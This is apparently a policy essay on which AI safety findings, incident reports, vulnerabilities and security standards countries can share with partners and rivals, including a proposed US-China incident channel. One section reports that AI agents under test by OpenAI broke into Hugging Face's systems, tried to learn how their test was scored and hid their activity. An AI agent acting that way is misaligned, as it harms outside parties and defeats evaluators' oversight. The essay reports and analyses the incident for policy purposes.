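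Neither study shows which safety methods companies keep secret. A company can say it works on interpretability without revealing its best technique, and a missing paper may mean that the company kept a result secret or that it had none. The two tests suggest where secrecy is most likely. Developers have a commercial reason to keep secret the methods that improve their products, and a security reason to keep secret the details of their filters. They have less to lose by publishing the general principles of anomaly detection. An official will still have to ask the developer about a particular method.

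### Could a safer rival be more dangerous?

Those who favour sharing safety methods argue that an unsafe system endangers people outside the country that built it. RAND's commentary accepts this, saying that the safety of AI systems concerns the United States wherever they are built. It recommends contact with Chinese experts but considers non-technical subjects safer, including risk management frameworks, red lines, and the lessons of setting up an AI safety institute.

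Technical exchange can help a rival's models improve, and safety measures may also encourage risk-taking. According to the commentary, sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". A more reliable system is more likely to be used in weapons or critical infrastructure. It might then make China a stronger competitor, start a crisis by failing during a military confrontation, or cause an accident whose effects spread beyond China's borders.

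Sharing a safety method can increase the number of accidents if the owner responds by using the system more. Suppose the method prevents a share *r* of the accidents that would otherwise happen per use, and the owner uses the system *k* times as much. The expected number of accidents is multiplied by *k*(1 − *r*), so it rises only if *k* is greater than 1/(1 − *r*). If the method prevents 90 per cent of accidents, use has to grow more than tenfold before the expected number rises. If it prevents 10 per cent, an increase in use of just over 11 per cent is enough.

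The greatest danger therefore comes from a method that inspires much more confidence than it deserves. RAND similarly worries about systems that are "marginally safer but still unreliable". The calculation treats every use as equally dangerous, so it understates the danger if the owner moves a system from answering customers' emails to choosing military targets. A country that shares a safety method can reduce this danger by honestly reporting how often the method fails.

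The effect of sharing a safety method depends largely on whether the rival is waiting for it before using a system. If a company already sells a chatbot and will keep selling it regardless, a better safeguard mainly makes accidents less likely. But if an army has held back an autonomous weapon because it is unreliable, a better safeguard could remove the main obstacle to using it. The commentary treats the military and civilian cases together, but they can call for opposite decisions about sharing.

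Choosing non-technical subjects does not avoid the problem either. RAND concedes that cooperation on some of them could have the same seatbelt effect, since a good risk management procedure can also make an organisation bolder. Its preference for those subjects therefore rests mainly on the danger of leaking technical insights. That danger varies by method and is much greater for an unpublished refinement of human-feedback training than for a general account of anomaly detection.

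#### Will they find it anyway?

People who favour sharing also argue that China's researchers are highly skilled and will eventually discover most of what American researchers know, so secrecy would only delay them. The RAND commentary partly accepts this argument but says that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress at the leading developers speeds up.

RAND is right that faster progress makes each month of a lead more valuable. AISI has made two estimates of how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models can complete is doubling. At the earlier estimate of eight months, a developer six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. At the more recent estimate of 4.7 months, the same developer's models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long.

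Withholding a safety method protects a lead in capabilities only if the method also improves capabilities. Keeping a better anomaly detector from China for six months would give the United States little advantage, and Chinese systems would run without the detector during that time. The rival will eventually find such methods anyway, which is a reason to share them now, because the sender gives up little and the safety benefit starts sooner.

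The exchange may also be uneven. RAND believes that the United States clearly leads China in technical safety research, so American researchers would probably give more than they received. It thinks the United States has more to learn from China about non-technical measures, such as the incident reporting that all three of China's existing AI regulations require. An American negotiator might reasonably ask China to share its experience with these measures in return for a safety method.

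### Permissive action links

Both sides of this argument can cite permissive action links, the nuclear weapon locks whose basic designs the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues base their account on *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of how countries transfer nuclear safety and security technology.

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever its leaders order their use and never otherwise. According to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, a modern permissive action link is designed to delay anyone who has a weapon until they enter the correct code, and it allows only a limited number of tries.

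The early locks did well on both tests. They made a weapon harder to misuse without making it more destructive, and knowing that the weapon needed a code did not reveal the code. Besides the shared benefit and the simple design, the RAND commentary cites a history of contact between American and Soviet experts as important to the exchange's success.

Cooperation with China and Pakistan was harder. The commentary says that circumstances tended to favour sharing with them too, but a lack of earlier engagement hindered it. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did hold exchanges between 1994 and 1999, on subjects such as storing and monitoring nuclear material, so the obstacle may have been a shallow or late relationship more than a complete lack of contact.

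American policymakers also feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher level of readiness, which could increase the overall risk. This is the closest historical parallel to the fear that safer AI will lead to bolder use. Officials took the danger seriously enough to treat it as a reason against sharing, but their concern does not show that Pakistan would have behaved as they feared.

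Three countries are too few to separate the effect of earlier contact from the effects of other differences between them, such as their relations with Washington. Still, building relationships early takes little effort. RAND recommends that American and Chinese specialists meet now, even if only to discuss points of agreement, so that they know one another if a more ambitious exchange becomes necessary.

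The comparison between nuclear locks and AI safety methods fails in several ways. A lock is added to a warhead, whereas training on human feedback changes the model itself and is part of what makes it useful. The superpowers could agree more easily on what counted as an unauthorised launch than the United States and China can on what counts as misuse of a chatbot. The American government also controlled the information about its nuclear locks, but much of the knowledge about AI safety belongs to companies, which may already have published it or may refuse to hand it over.

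Simplicity is another difference. An AI safety method may work only after long adjustment to a particular model, and explaining those adjustments could reveal the model's architecture or training. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could share a technique that reliably stopped AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, provided it reduced overall risk and revealed no sensitive information. A technique that worked on any model could quite easily avoid revealing sensitive information, but one that depended on the inner details of the sender's best model probably could not.

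## Incident reports, vulnerabilities and security arrangements

Incident information is among the most urgent things to share across borders and among the easiest to misuse. When a safeguard fails or someone breaks into a developer's network, people who run similar systems need to hear about it quickly, because the same attack may work on theirs. They can't repair a flaw if they are told only that a widely used model has a serious one, but a description specific enough to help them also shows attackers how to reach anyone who hasn't made the repair.

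In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues describe how more than 20 leaders and experts ranked ways to improve AI security. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The experts meant sharing among AI developers, other companies and governments. They ranked higher a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, so their ranking only weakly supports sharing with a rival.

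### Who needs to know about a flaw

Often only one organisation can repair a flaw, and it needs the details much more than anyone else does. Suppose that without a warning a software maker would take eight weeks to find and repair a flaw, and that attackers have a 3 per cent chance of finding it each week. The chance that the attackers find it first is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 per cent. If a private warning cuts the wait to two weeks but has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, the total risk falls to about 8 per cent. If the sender also warns nine organisations that cannot repair the flaw, each just as likely to leak it, the risk rises to about 23 per cent, slightly higher than if nobody had been warned.

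The calculation uses invented numbers and treats the leaks as independent, but it shows why the number of recipients matters so much. The other nine organisations may still need to protect themselves. They can often do so by following an instruction, such as to switch off a feature until the maker issues an update. The instruction gives an attacker some hint about where to look, but much less than a description of the flaw would. A label such as the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how far recipients may share something, can stop a well-meaning partner from forwarding the details, but it doesn't prevent theft.

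Some flaws are never fully repaired, such as a prompt that defeats an open-weight model's safeguards on copies people have already downloaded. A rule to withhold details until a flaw is repaired then means withholding them indefinitely, and the sender has to decide whether more people would use the prompt to test their defences or to do harm.

### Taking an incident report apart

An incident report usually mixes five kinds of information: that an incident happened, its effects, its cause, any flaw that remains unfixed, and the victim's defences. The schemes described earlier either treat a report as one item or don't cover reports, so the starting points in this table are inferences from the schemes' reasoning.

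| Part | Who needs it | How it could do harm | Friendly institute | Rival government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of the incident | Anyone running a similar system | Alerts the intruder; may reveal a capability | Share | Share if the incident could affect the rival |
| Effects | People who must judge how serious it is | Shows an attacker what worked | Share | Share in general terms |
| Cause | People who could make the same mistake | Reveals how a developer works or how investigators found out | Share the general cause; decide on details case by case | Case by case |
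| Unrepaired flaw | Whoever can repair it | Lets others exploit it | Withhold, unless the institute can help to repair it | Withhold, unless only the rival can repair it |
| Victim's defences | The victim and the people it hires | Helps to plan the next attack | Withhold | Withhold |

The fact that an incident occurred is usually the safest part to disclose, with two exceptions. If the intruder is still inside the network, an announcement alerts them that they have been detected. If the intruder was an unreleased model, the announcement reveals that its developer has a model that can break into such a network.

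Details of an attack's effects can be sensitive even after the attack is over. An attacker outside a power company's network may not be able to tell whether an attack cut off a whole city or did nothing. A report that it disabled three substations, and that engineers needed six hours to restore them, reveals both what the attack did and how quickly the company can recover. A rival government that had nothing to do with the attack could use the same facts. The phrase "a regional power failure lasting several hours" is usually enough to convey how serious the incident was.

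The cause of an incident is easy to confuse with a security flaw. If a tester accidentally left a test system connected to the internet and has since disconnected it, the connection was the cause, but no flaw remains. Describing the cause lets other testers look for the same mistake and gives an attacker little. If an intruder instead got in through a fault in software that thousands of other companies use, the cause includes a flaw that is still open almost everywhere, and the person writing the report has to separate the two.

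Investigators sometimes name the culprit in an incident report. This can reveal how they identified the culprit, for instance through access to the culprit's own computers, so the name may need more protection than the description of what went wrong.

A developer in a rival country may be the only party that can fix a flaw in its model. If an American institute finds a flaw in a Chinese open-weight model that American hospitals use, the Chinese developer is best placed to fix it for all users. An intelligence service might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The institute then has to weigh that use against the danger to American hospitals, which will keep running the faulty model while the flaw stays secret.

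### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Six competing companies already exchange this kind of information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that wrote the reporting tiers for biology, signed a voluntary agreement to share it. The members in the first trial are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories:

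- vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards, or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might be behind them and the technical signs they leave
- capabilities of concern, such as skills that would help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks, or run a model without human control

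The categories carry different risks. A leaked vulnerability helps attackers directly, while attackers mainly learn from a leaked threat report that someone has noticed the threat. A company that reports a capability of concern shows its competitors how strong its model is, so members take the greatest commercial risk when they report in this third category.

The agreement limits access to information and also lets members use what they receive only for listed purposes, which include detecting threats, testing models and finding weaknesses in their own systems. Most classification schemes specify who may have an item and in what form, but not what the recipient may do with it afterwards. Limits on use would be useful between governments too, but they are hard to check. A company can find out whether a competitor published its report, but cannot easily tell whether the report influenced the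 competitor's plans for its next model.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published by the Forum in February 2026, covers the first year of the agreement. Members shared security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, under legal and technical arrangements that protected intellectual property and complied with competition law. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, and to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to publish.

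The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) adds that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither paper gives the number of items shared, the time members took to repair a flaw, or an example of an improvement. The papers are decent evidence that competitors will share such information when they can agree on terms, but much weaker evidence of how much the sharing helps. The Forum could publish a count of repaired vulnerabilities without exposing any of them.

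#### Sharing, reporting and responding

Much of the May paper is about keeping three activities separate. Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary, and it runs in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set threshold. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. The Forum warns that a system designed for one of these may work badly for the others. For example, if joining an information-sharing group exposes a company to new reporting duties, the company will tell the group less.

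The Forum's members would have to comply with those duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. Thurnherr makes a similar point about institutes that depend on developers' goodwill. Another danger is that a company could tell its competitors about a serious incident in confidence and then treat the matter as closed. A reporting threshold that depends only on the event would prevent this, because the company would have to report to the authority no matter what it had told anyone else.

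The Forum recommends clear reporting thresholds and suggests voluntary channels for minor incidents and near misses. It also warns that deadlines that assume investigators already know the root cause will produce hasty, unreliable reports. Each part of the report could instead have its own deadline, with notice of the incident due within hours, its effects within days, and its cause once investigators have established it.

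The agreement has a large limitation as a model for exchanges between countries, because all six companies are American or American-owned and share a legal system in which one could sue another for breaking the agreement. The Forum is exploring ways to share information with governments, but an official who receives a member's information should not assume that a foreign partner may also see it.

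### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it was clear who was responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports the same day.

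The incident became public three days after it ended, the probable culprit after seven days, and the detailed accounts after 44. If Hugging Face had waited until it could explain everything, other platforms would have gone six weeks without a warning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how and why the agents worked together. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal its answers. This suggests that the scoring system needs as much protection as the answers, and testers can act on that without knowing which weakness let the agents in.

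VOA, citing Reuters, reported the number of agents, the name of the platform and the agents' efforts to hide their activity. It omitted the route they took, the weaknesses they used and Hugging Face's defences. A general reader can understand the incident without those details. Their absence from a news story does not mean that the companies kept them secret, and the three technical reports may contain some of them.

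The outside reports are also useful in diplomacy. OpenAI had obvious reasons to present its own conduct well, and a foreign government can compare the company's account with METR's findings. A Chinese ministry might distrust both, since all the investigators were American.

### The US-China incident channel

A similar break-in at a Chinese company could have led to a crisis. For a week after the attack ended, the company would have had evidence of an intrusion from American systems but no explanation from the United States. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

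US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. He left export controls on chips out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng also held the first official AI dialogue around that time, as part of their trade talks, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* from the Chinese state broadcaster's 央视新闻.

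Presidents Trump and Xi then approved the idea. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements, which commit both countries to "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American text calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence. Neither announcement defines "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who will answer at each end.

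#### What would trigger a notice

Analysts have suggested several triggers for a notice, which differ in what the sender must know first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Under this trigger, a government could send a notice as soon as it knew that an agent had broken in.

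Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Focusing on such harm would produce fewer notices and reveal less about each country's models. However, the sender would have to wait until it knew the effects, and by then the victim might have drawn its own conclusions.

His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure are affected. Her distinction is useful for deciding how to respond, but it is a poor trigger for reporting because it depends on the cause. A government is unlikely to report its own deliberate attack, and it may take days to show that an event was an accident.

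A low threshold works best for the first notice, with any intrusion enough to trigger it, at least when the intruder has crossed from one country into the other. Near misses that stay inside a developer's own network do not need to be reported through a channel between rival countries, because the other country has nothing to repair and the notice would reveal what an unreleased model can do.

Triolo points out that neither government can pass on an incident it has not heard about. Both would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on when to notify each other. Information would go from the developer to its own government and then to the foreign government, which takes longer than a direct call but lets officials remove sensitive details.

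#### Protecting the details

Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. He expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes or new regulators. VOA does not quote any analyst on what those staff should leave out of a notice.

A first notice could give the time of the incident, the kind of foreign system affected, whether the activity is continuing, any steps the recipient can take to limit the damage, and the name of someone to call. It would not need to name the model, describe an unfixed flaw or explain how the developer noticed the incident. The recipient's reply needs as much care, because a full list of damaged systems would show the sender how effective such an attack could be.

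The victim may not believe a short notice, however, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also say "this was an accident". The victim will want evidence, and the best evidence is often the logs of what the agents did, which may contain details of both the model and the flaw. The sender can offer some reassurance without sharing them by stopping the agents at once and letting the victim see the intrusion end. If that is not enough, it could show a selection of logs to a few technical staff, which is easier if the two sides have agreed on a procedure in advance.

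Chinese commentators may also want the channel to do more than issue warnings. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, calls for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report. It argues that without reports there will be no record of cases, and so no way to learn how the risks develop.

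A record of that kind is valuable for safety research, but it needs to include causes as well as facts, and it is subject to the aggregation effect. Twenty brief notices might together show which developer has the most trouble controlling its agents, or how the length of its models' attacks is growing. It would therefore be better to keep emergency notices separate from the shared record, and to add entries to the record only after a review. Incidents that are already public would be a sensible place to start. Officials could practise, without revealing anything new, by writing the notice that one country would have sent the other about the Hugging Face incident.

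#### Where the channel stood in November 2026

The American announcement promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese one promised it in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

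The official dialogue was to be a separate meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives the date as the 27th, evidently of November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. As of late November, public reporting had not confirmed that the meeting took place or that the channel was working. Until a government names a contact point and says what counts as an incident, anyone with an urgent warning for the other side should plan to use existing diplomatic and technical contacts.

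### Security standards and actual defences

Countries can prevent some incidents by helping each other protect their models. Gekker and colleagues recommend technical standards that give organisations a measurable baseline for security. Some of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, and they disclose that the company could profit from wider use of such standards. The recommendation is still reasonable, and standards are one of the easier things to share across borders.

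A standard describes what any organisation should achieve. It might require two people to approve every copy of a model's weights. A thief who reads this learns that bribing one employee will not be enough, which may discourage an attempt. The standard does not include the names of the two people, the software that records their approval, or whether a particular organisation follows the rule. Thousands of organisations could meet the same requirement in different ways, so knowing the rule does not give anyone a way into a particular building or network.

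A description of one organisation's defences contains details that the standard leaves out, which may include the staff with access, the products that guard the network and the activity that sets off an alarm. It may also show where practice falls short of the rule, for instance that the second approval does not yet apply to backup copies. An auditor's list of unmet requirements is the most dangerous of these documents, because a thief could use it to decide which defences to avoid and which to test first. A partner in another country has little use for the list unless they are helping to correct the problems.

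A statement that an organisation meets a certain security standard falls between the two. A partner who is about to send it model weights needs to know whether it meets the standard. But RAND, for example, defines its security levels by the attacker each should stop, so a developer that announces it has reached the level for criminal gangs also tells foreign intelligence services that it does not claim to stop them. The developer can instead tell the partner its level in confidence.

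Sharing security standards with a rival involves a conflict of interest that sharing with an ally does not. The United States would benefit if Chinese developers kept dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, but the same precautions could make it harder for American intelligence services to learn what those models can do. Whether sharing is worthwhile may depend on the level of security. Measures against amateurs and criminal gangs protect everybody and hardly hinder a spy agency, while measures against the most capable states mainly protect the rival from governments such as the sender's. Much of this guidance is already public, however, and withholding that part has no security benefit.

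The distinction between a general rule and a particular organisation's defences also applies to national infrastructure. A government can tell other countries that power companies should be able to run their grids by hand if an AI control system fails, and those countries can adopt the rule and test their own companies against it. A country should not share its list of companies that failed the test abroad, because the list shows an attacker where a single intrusion would do the most damage.

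## How the level of detail and the age of information change its sensitivity

A list of the power companies that failed a safety test is more dangerous than the rule they broke, because it is more specific. Most findings in AI safety research can also be stated in more or less detail, so an official who can't share the detailed version can often share a vaguer one. Many secrets also become less sensitive over time, because rivals discover them on their own. However, some keep their value for decades, and a few become more dangerous with age.

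### Five levels of detail

Five levels are enough for most decisions. Each one includes everything in the levels before it.

- A general conclusion states what someone found, without figures.
- A rounded result adds approximate figures.
- An outline of the method explains in general terms how the researchers got the result.
- A repeatable method contains enough for a skilled team to get the same result.
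- Working files are the code, test tasks and logs themselves, which save the recipient from having to rebuild anything.

Each part of an evaluation, such as the elicitation settings, can be described at any of these levels, from vague to exact. The table uses an invented finding about a model already on sale. Its tiers are judgements that extend the published schemes.

| Level | What the institute would send | Network of friendly institutes | Rival government |
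|---|---|---|---|
| General conclusion | "A model now on sale can take over a small office network without human help." | Share | Share |
| Rounded result | "It succeeded in about four of ten attempts. The best model a year ago never did." | Share | Case by case |
| Outline of method | "We gave it ordinary hacking tools and a day for each attempt, and a second copy of the model checked its plans." | Share | Case by case |
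| Repeatable method | The exact prompts, the tool settings, the layout of the network and the grading rules | Case by case | Withhold |
| Working files | The files for the simulated network, the scripts and the full logs of all ten attempts | Withhold | Withhold |

For the friendly network, the tier first changes between the outline and the repeatable method. Someone who stole the outline would learn that a second copy of the model helps but would still have to work out what to tell it, whereas someone with the repeatable method could start the next day. The working files need even more protection because the ten logs, each covering up to a day, may contain a worked attack or details of the developer's system and are too long for anyone to check line by line.

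The tier changes for the rival as soon as the information includes figures. The rival can buy the model and try it, so it learns little from the general conclusion. But if its own testers have succeeded only one time in ten, they learn from "four of ten" that a better method exists and roughly how much they would gain from it.

Even a short statement can reveal most of a secret. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, and could pay for its own programme with much less fear of wasting the money. Thurnherr makes a similar point about leaked test results, which could lead a rival to try research it would otherwise have thought unpromising. Anyone classifying information therefore has to consider its level of detail together with what the recipient already believes. A general conclusion that surprises experts may need more protection than a repeatable method that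 confirms what they expected.

An outline can also give away facts its writer did not mean to reveal. Guest and Williams warn that a developer who explains how it audits models for possible misuse might reveal the models' architecture or training data. For instance, an outline that mentions a check on how a model handles laboratory images reveals that the model can read images and perhaps that its developer trained it on laboratory material.

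A recipient can't check a conclusion without knowing where it came from, which is a drawback of sharing only vague information. Thurnherr has no doubt that detailed results would do more to build trust between institutes and agreement about what the best models can do. An official can decide how much detail to share by asking what the recipient needs to do with the information. A minister who has to decide whether to warn companies needs the general conclusion. A foreign institute that wants to compare the finding with its own tests needs the figures and the outline, and one that suspects a mistake in the grading needs the repeatable method. The right level is the lowest one that lets the recipient do the job. That level may be quite low. The basic designs of permissive action links, for example, were enough to be useful to the Soviet Union.

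### Structure and numbers in a risk model

An institute can remove detail from a risk model and keep it useful by sharing the model's structure without its parameter values, which are the probabilities and costs attached to each step. In an invented model of an attack on a power company, the intruder has to enter the network (a 50 per cent chance), reach the control system (20 per cent) and disable the backup (10 per cent). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 per cent chance of a blackout.

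A foreign regulator can use the structure straight away by asking its own companies how they would stop each step. The numbers would help it much less, since they describe another company's network. They would help an attacker more than the regulator, because they show that entry is easy and that the backup is the hardest obstacle. The example fits the view, held by some participants at the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, that the numbers may be more sensitive than the structure.

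The participants would share some structural components only with trusted technical bodies. If the power company's model contained an unexpected step, such as a route from the billing system to the control system, that step would be more useful to an attacker than all the probabilities. A reviewer should look for steps that an outsider could not have guessed.

A ranking of protective measures is more detailed than the structure of a risk model but less detailed than its numbers. Suppose better passwords would cut the chance of entry from 50 to 40 per cent, and an offline backup would cut the chance that an intruder then disables the system from 10 to 2 per cent. The passwords reduce the total risk by a fifth and the backup reduces it by four fifths, so the company should start with the backup. It can share that advice without sharing the figures. Jackson and colleagues add that two risk models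 can disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the measures in the same order. A ranking may therefore be more reliable than the numbers, as well as less revealing.

### Agreeing on the level in advance

Governments that distrust each other can agree on the level of detail before anyone collects the information. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), which lets its members photograph each other's territory from the air, limits ground resolution, the smallest distance between two objects at which they can still be told apart. The resolution may be no finer than 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but can't read the numbers painted on them.

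Other rules stop a member from getting around the limit. Every sensor must be of a type that all members can buy. The sensors must stay covered on the way to and from the agreed route, with covers that can only be removed from outside the aircraft. The crew may not record radio signals. Each country may fly over another only as often as the other may fly over it. Bucknall and colleagues note that the host may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own aircraft instead.

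Advance notice also protects the host. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), visitors must give it 72 hours before they arrive, which allows the host to suspend a sensitive exercise. The host can't close off any part of its territory, though, so it can hide what a base is doing that week but not that the base exists.

Two institutes could copy the idea by agreeing, before a joint test, to exchange success rates only as "under 25 per cent", "25 to 75 per cent" or "over 75 per cent". Because every report would have the same form, a short one would not suggest that the testers had found something alarming. The comparison is limited because an inspector can measure a camera's resolution, while a partner who receives "25 to 75 per cent" can't tell whether the sender put the result in the right band. The detail in a written report also has no unit like the centimetre.

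Better technology can also disrupt an agreed level of detail. In 2016 Russia asked to fit digital sensors to one of its observation aircraft. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017), some people objected that the sensors would give Russia more precise intelligence than other members had. The treaty sends such questions to a standing commission of its members, and an agreement on AI test results would need a similar body. The treaty's limits worked between the United States and Russia for more than 18 years, but they did not keep the two countries in the treaty when relations collapsed. The United States left in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

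### The aggregation effect

A fixed level of detail protects a single report better than a series of reports. Suppose an institute publishes an average score of 52 per cent for six released models on a hacking test. A month later it sends a partner an updated average of 56 per cent for seven models, without naming the new one or giving its score. The partner can subtract the old total (6 × 52 = 312) from the new total (7 × 56 = 392) to find that the seventh model scored 80 per cent. If that model is unreleased, the institute has disclosed a result it meant to withhold, even though each average was harmless on its own.

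Rounding hides the score only if it is coarse enough. If the institute had rounded both averages to the nearest whole number, the partner could still work out that the score was between about 73 and 87 per cent. Rounded to the nearest ten, the averages would have been 50 and 60, and the partner could have concluded only that the model scored at least 55 per cent.

Items of different kinds can combine in the same way. For example, a report might place a model's success rate between 25 and 75 per cent, and a press release might mention that the model passed the 60 per cent mark at which its developer adds extra safeguards. Anyone who reads both can work out that the rate is between 60 and 75 per cent. The two writers may work in different organisations and not know of each other.

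This makes aggregation hard to catch when an item is released. An institute needs a register of what it has sent, to whom, when and at what level of detail. Whoever checks a new item should compare it with the register and with what is public, and should assume that friendly recipients talk to each other. The register will become one of the institute's most sensitive documents, so few people should have access to it.

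Officials can also use the aggregation effect as an excuse to withhold harmless information, because almost any fact might reveal something sensitive when combined with others. An official who wants to withhold a harmless item on these grounds should name the other facts and the conclusion that someone could draw from the combination, as in the example of the two averages. If nobody can do that after a proper search, the item should get the tier it would have on its own.

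### Signalling by topic

A delegation's choice of subjects can hint at what its country's models can do. Guest and Williams point out that news of a developer suddenly tightening its precautions may give a similar hint. This news matters only when outsiders could not have seen the change, but many precautions are invisible from outside, such as dividing secrets among staff or restricting how employees use a model.

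How much a listener learns from a delegation's choice of opening subject depends on how differently the delegation would have behaved without the capability. Suppose one side thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other has a model that can help design biological weapons. It expects a delegation with such a model to open with that subject 60 per cent of the time, and a delegation without one to do so 30 per cent of the time. If the delegation opens with it, the estimate rises to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 33 per cent. The delegation may not have such a model, and a false alarm about biological weapons could do as much harm as a true disclosure.

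One remedy is for the two sides to take their agenda from a published list of risks and fix the order months ahead. The delegation will then open with biological weapons just as often whatever its developers have built, so the estimate stays at 20 per cent. The delegation also has to keep subjects on the agenda, because dropping one after three meetings can attract as much attention as adding it.

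A fixed agenda leaves out recently discovered dangers. When one comes up, the government has to decide whether a deliberate warning is worth what it reveals. The fixed agenda prevents a delegate from making that decision alone by dwelling on a subject that worries them.

### Why most technical leads expire

A rival's researchers read the same published papers, face similar problems and often try similar solutions. They can also study a competitor's products for clues and hire people who have worked elsewhere. Most technical secrets therefore give only a temporary lead. If rivals would find a method *L* months after its discovery, and someone shares it with them when it is *a* months old, sharing it saves them about *L* − *a* months. Once *a* is greater than *L*, sharing it saves them no time.

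For instance, if rivals would develop a method themselves in four months, sharing it after one month saves them about three. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, as estimated, those three months are worth a little under a quarter of the computing power for a training run. Sharing the method after five months gives away almost nothing, though it may still help a slower rival.

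Nobody knows *L* exactly, but a rough range is enough for many decisions. If *L* is equally likely to be anything from four to seven months, then on average sharing after one month gives away four and a half months, and sharing after five months gives away about three weeks. Sharing after seven months gives away nothing.

Information also becomes less useful to share as it ages. A warning that models can now break into a certain kind of network helps only while defenders have time to act on it. If the capability will reach freely available models in six months and officials take five months to approve the warning, defenders have one month left to prepare. By the time information is no longer sensitive, it is often no longer useful either, so reviewers should start with whatever the recipient needs soonest.

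### How long rivals take to catch up

The best available figures compare open-weight models with the leading closed ones. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. An Epoch AI estimate from an earlier period was three months on average.

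UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its lag for hacking has therefore narrowed, while Epoch AI's general average has grown slightly, and neither change reliably predicts the next one. AISI cautions that its result can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

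These figures measure how long others take to reach the same test scores. That lag is a weak proxy for how long others will take to learn a particular method, which is what an official usually wants to know.

One reason is that the measured lag of open-weight models depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside companies, some of which may run them badly. In a joint British and American test of attacks against flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, was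 far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

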